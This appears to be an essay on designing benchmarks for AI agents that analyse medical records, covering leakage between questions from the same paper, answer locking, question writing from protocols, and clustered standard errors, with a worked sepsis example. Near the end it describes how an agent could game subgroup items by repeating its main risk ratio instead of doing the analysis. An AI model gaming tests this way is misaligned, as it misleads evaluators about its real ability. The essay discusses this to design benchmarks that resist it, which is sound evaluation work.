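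This design needs a lot of papers. The 405 questions in *SciPredict* took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. Language models can make writing the questions cheaper, but they can't increase the number of suitable studies, and RWE-bench found only 162.

A benchmark that takes one result from each paper can still include secondary results. With 162 papers, a builder could take the main result from 81 and a subgroup or sensitivity analysis from the other 81. The benchmark would then test both skills without leakage between items. Neither RWE-bench nor *BioStudyBench* does this. The drawback is that the benchmark couldn't test whether an agent that found a paper's main result could also check it.

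### Separate sessions

The person running the benchmark can keep several results per paper by giving the agent each item in a new session, with an empty workspace and no memory of the other items.

The main drawback of separate sessions is the extra computation. In RWE-bench, MiniMax-M2.1 used an average of more than 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task in the OpenHands scaffold. With six items per paper, there would be 972 sessions instead of 162, and the agent would have to select the patients again in each one. If each session used as many tokens as a whole task does now, one pass through the benchmark would take about 1.4 billion tokens instead of 230 million.

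Letting the agent select the patients once, saving a copy of its workspace, and starting every item from that copy would use less computation. RWE-bench's software already runs each task in an isolated environment, with a database account that it deletes afterwards, so this would be a fairly small change. A mistake in the patient selection would affect all six items, but the same would happen in a real study.

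### Locking the main answer first

Another option is to ask all the questions in one session but in a fixed order. The agent answers the main question first, and the system locks that answer before showing the questions about subgroups and sensitivity analyses. The agent therefore can't use hints in those later questions to improve its main answer.

RWE-bench already has most of what this requires, but it gives feedback on whether answers to its gate questions are correct. The system should instead reply "answer recorded" to every answer, right or wrong, and move on.

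With this change, agents that answered wrongly would also see the masked sentences. Unless the builder also rewrote those sentences, these agents would learn the main result from a phrase like "increased survival" before the later questions.

Locking protects only the answers that the agent has already submitted. If a later question refers to a benefit that "persisted" in patients over 65, the agent can't go back and change its main answer, but it learns the answer for older patients. An agent can also usually get the direction right for every subgroup by repeating its main answer. That isn't a leak if the agent worked out the main result itself, but it makes questions about direction a poor test of subgroup analysis.

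### Writing the questions before reading the results

With all these designs, whoever writes the questions may still know the results, which can affect the wording. Vivalt avoided this in the study of economic forecasts by having models write the questions from research plans.

The plans came from the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register randomised trials, and the Open Science Framework, where researchers in many fields post study plans. Claude Opus 5 proposed questions for 39 studies, 37 of them randomised, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions for coverage, duplicates and clarity. Neither model received the finished papers. One question asks for a treatment's effect, in percentage points, on the probability that a shop visitor buys something. The forecaster must give the sign as well as the size, so the wording doesn't reveal the direction of the effect.

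The questions covered both primary and secondary results, including effects in subgroups and at different points in time, so nobody had to sort one kind from the other. The models wrote 14,103 questions, but most had no unique numerical answer in the papers. A separate step extracted the published results and matched them one to one with the questions, which produced 5,307 pairs. Vivalt could convert 3,171 of these to a common scale. Further exclusions, mainly of poor matches, left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

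Reviewers scored each of these matches from 0 to 100 for how well the question fitted the published result, without seeing the forecasts. Only pairs that scored at least 60 stayed in. Blinding prevented anyone from keeping a doubtful match because a model had forecast it well, but it couldn't correct for authors' choices about what to report. A question about a planned subgroup stays in only if the paper reports that subgroup, and authors may be more likely to report a striking result.

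A plan can also contain results. Five of the 39 plans included findings from a pilot, a small trial run of the experiment. In a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions, the pilot showed differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Two other plans contained figures from the main study, such as how many people took up the treatment, and Vivalt removed these before forecasting.

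Leaving out the papers with pilot findings removed 611 of the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026, but raised GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error only from 0.021 to 0.023 squared standard deviations. These figures pool primary outcomes with subgroup effects.

Vivalt doesn't say explicitly whether a model received all the questions about a study in one request. The paper describes requests that contain a study's protocol and "forecasting questions", and mentions follow-up requests for a few missing forecasts, so several questions probably shared a request. Sharing a request matters little for leakage, since the questions contained no results from the main study and the models got no feedback. But it could make the forecasts for one study more alike, because a model that misjudges the study may repeat the mistake in every answer.

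A builder could use the same method for a test of data analysis. One model would write questions from the protocol text, and a separate step would look for the answers in the paper. Because the model would not have seen the results, it could not hint at them with a word like "persisted". However, researchers seldom register studies of existing hospital records, so the builder would usually have to take the protocol from the published methods section, which can itself contain hints. The builder might also have to write ten questions for every one it keeps.

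### Asking before the results are public

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by collecting predictions before the results come out. It is a platform for predicting the results of randomised drug trials. Trial registrations list the treatment groups and outcomes in advance, so software can generate questions from them. Most ask whether the treatment was significantly better than the comparison on one outcome. Participants submit their predictions before a three-month window opens, and the platform scores only predictions for trials whose first results appear during that window. The plan was for four rounds a year, starting in summer 2026.

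Secondary outcomes don't need to be excluded, because participants submit every prediction before any answers are public. Wang and colleagues also released two test sets based on 2025 cutoff dates. The first has 605 questions covering 314 trials, and 44% of the questions are about secondary outcomes. The second has 857 questions covering 240 trials, and 65% are about secondary outcomes.

An early result from the same trial, such as an interim or subgroup analysis presented at a conference, could still reveal a later one. *CT Open* therefore drops the whole trial if it finds any result from before the window. Under a similar rule, Vivalt excluded one experiment because a preprint had already reported on one of its treatment arms.

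The platform searches for early results using two language models with web search, a separate web search system and several databases of papers. To check this process, the researchers spent two to four hours looking for earlier results for each of 50 trials that had passed. They found none for 49. For the other, they found a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, so they removed the trial.

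The protection is temporary, because published results can enter the training data of later models. *CT Open* tests prediction rather than analysis, since participants don't get the patients' records. To test analysis in the same way, a builder would need to find unpublished studies of data that agents can already access, then collect the agents' answers before the papers appear. This would prevent nearly every kind of leak from the paper, but there are probably few such studies, and the builder would have to wait for the results.

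### Scoring results from the same paper

If a benchmark keeps several results per paper, its scoring has to account for local item dependence. The simplest method is to average the scores within each paper and then average across papers, so every paper counts equally.

Vivalt does this, and it affects the ranking. Two of the 21 papers released since May supplied 594 of the 862 questions. Claude Fable 5 had the fifth-lowest error of six models when each paper had equal weight, but the second-lowest when each question did. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but they show how much two long papers can influence a result.

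The other method keeps the item as the unit and corrects the margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups:

> SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers all pairs of different items from the same paper, counting each pair in both orders. If an agent tends to get a paper's items all right or all wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a paper are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

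On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for clustering roughly tripled Miller's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

A builder who is still planning a benchmark can use the same factor as for the size of a blind test, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the design effect. Here m is again the number of items per paper and ρ the correlation between their scores. Dividing the total number of items, n, by this factor shows how many independent items would carry the same information:

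> effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

RWE-bench has 366 gate questions from 162 papers, or 2.26 per paper. If the correlation is 0.5, they carry as much information as 225 independent items:

> 366 / (1 + 1.26 × 0.5) ≈ 225

Suppose the builders had kept enough additional results for six items per paper, or 972 in total:

> 972 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 278

The extra 606 items would add only as much information as 53 independent ones, and the margin of error would shrink by about 10%. With this correlation, no number of items per paper could take the effective total above 324. The gain is larger if the correlation is lower:

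| Items per paper | Total items | Effective items if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 162 | 162 | 162 | 162 |
| 2.26 | 366 | 325 | 266 | 225 |
| 6 | 972 | 648 | 389 | 278 |

The 0.5 is a plausible assumption. If all groups were the same size, Miller's figures would imply correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for a maths test that repeats each question in ten languages, and 0.1 for another reading test. RWE-bench is probably towards the upper end of this range, because one mistake in selecting patients can spoil every answer in a task.

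The figure of 225 is also slightly too high, because the calculation assumes every paper has the same number of items. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the formula for unequal groups, which uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean). With a coefficient of 0.5, the 366 questions would be equivalent to about 191 independent ones, although this version tends to overstate the reduction.

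At a correlation of 0.5, precision is a weak reason to keep additional results. A better reason is that they test different skills, but a builder needs to score them separately to measure those skills. With one main item and five additional ones per paper, additional results would make up five-sixths of a combined average.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) shows that clustering standard errors can make margins of error much too wide when researchers sampled individuals directly from the population of interest. Clustering is correct if they first sampled groups from a larger population and then individuals within those groups. A benchmark made from papers resembles the second case if its score is meant to apply to other papers too.

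In RWE-bench's published results, the best agent scored 71.2% on gate questions, with a standard error of 1.5 points over three runs of the same tasks. This standard error measures how much the score varies when the agent repeats the benchmark, not how much it would change with different papers. A single run on the equivalent of 225 independent items would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the average of three runs would have a somewhat smaller one.

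Comparisons between agents can be more precise than this suggests, because agents tend to do badly on the same papers. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two agents on each question and then the standard error of those differences, with a correction for clustering if needed. If two agents each have a standard error of 3 points and their scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points with this method and 4.2 without it.

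### A protocol for the sepsis paper

A builder could put the questions in a fixed order and have someone who hasn't seen the results write them. The benchmark could then keep the sepsis paper's main result, its subgroup analysis by age and its sensitivity analysis.

1. **Clean the protocol text.** A person deletes every sentence that reveals a result. The descriptions of the age groups and the sensitivity analysis go into a separate file for later.
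2. **Write the questions.** A model writes them from the cleaned text and the separate file, without the abstract or results. A second model finds the answers in the paper, and a person checks the matches and the wording.
3. **Ask the main question.** The agent selects its patients and saves the table. It then reports whether 28-day mortality was lower, higher or not clearly different with the drug, and gives the risk ratio with its confidence interval. The system locks these answers and replies "answer recorded".
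4. **Ask about age.** The agent now receives the definition of the age groups. It reports mortality with and without the drug in each group, and whether the drug's effect clearly differed between them. The system locks these answers too.
5. **Ask about early deaths.** The agent reports what share of the deaths in each treatment group happened on the first day, then recalculates the risk ratio without those patients.

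The later questions need care, because an agent could try to reuse its main answer. The risk ratio is 0.78 for older patients (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.91) and 0.81 in the sensitivity analysis (0.70 to 0.94), and both intervals contain the main result of 0.75. If the builder accepted any number in the interval, as *BioStudyBench* does, an agent could pass both items by repeating 0.75, without doing either analysis.

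The protocol therefore also asks for numbers that differ more from the main result:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer copied from the main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortality over 65, with and without the drug | 21% and 27% | 15% and 20% |
| Mortality at 65 or under, with and without the drug | 9% and 13% | 15% and 20% |
| Share of deaths on the first day, with and without the drug | 3.3% and 12.5% | None available |

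A tolerance of two percentage points would allow for small differences in patient selection and still reject the copied numbers. The tolerance for first-day deaths should be tighter, perhaps one point, because 3.3% is small. The builder can use these questions only if the paper or its supplement reports the numbers, since abstracts rarely do.

The drug's effect doesn't clearly differ by age. Dividing the older patients' risk ratio by the younger patients' gives 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.51, which includes 1. The agent could easily guess "no clear difference", so it should get credit for that answer only if its death rates for both age groups are also correct.

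Suppose an agent answers the main question and both parts of the age question correctly, but fails to exclude the early deaths. It scores 1 on the main result and 0.5 on the additional results, the average of 1 for age and 0 for early deaths. The builder then averages each of these two scores across all papers and calculates the standard error of each average from the variation between papers.

To check for remaining leaks, the builder can ask the age and early-death questions in separate sessions for a sample of papers, starting each session from the agent's saved patient table. If the agent does clearly worse in the separate sessions than in the full sequence, a person should reread the earlier questions for hints. The difference may also arise because the agent reused code from an earlier answer, so the person should check its log before rewriting any questions.
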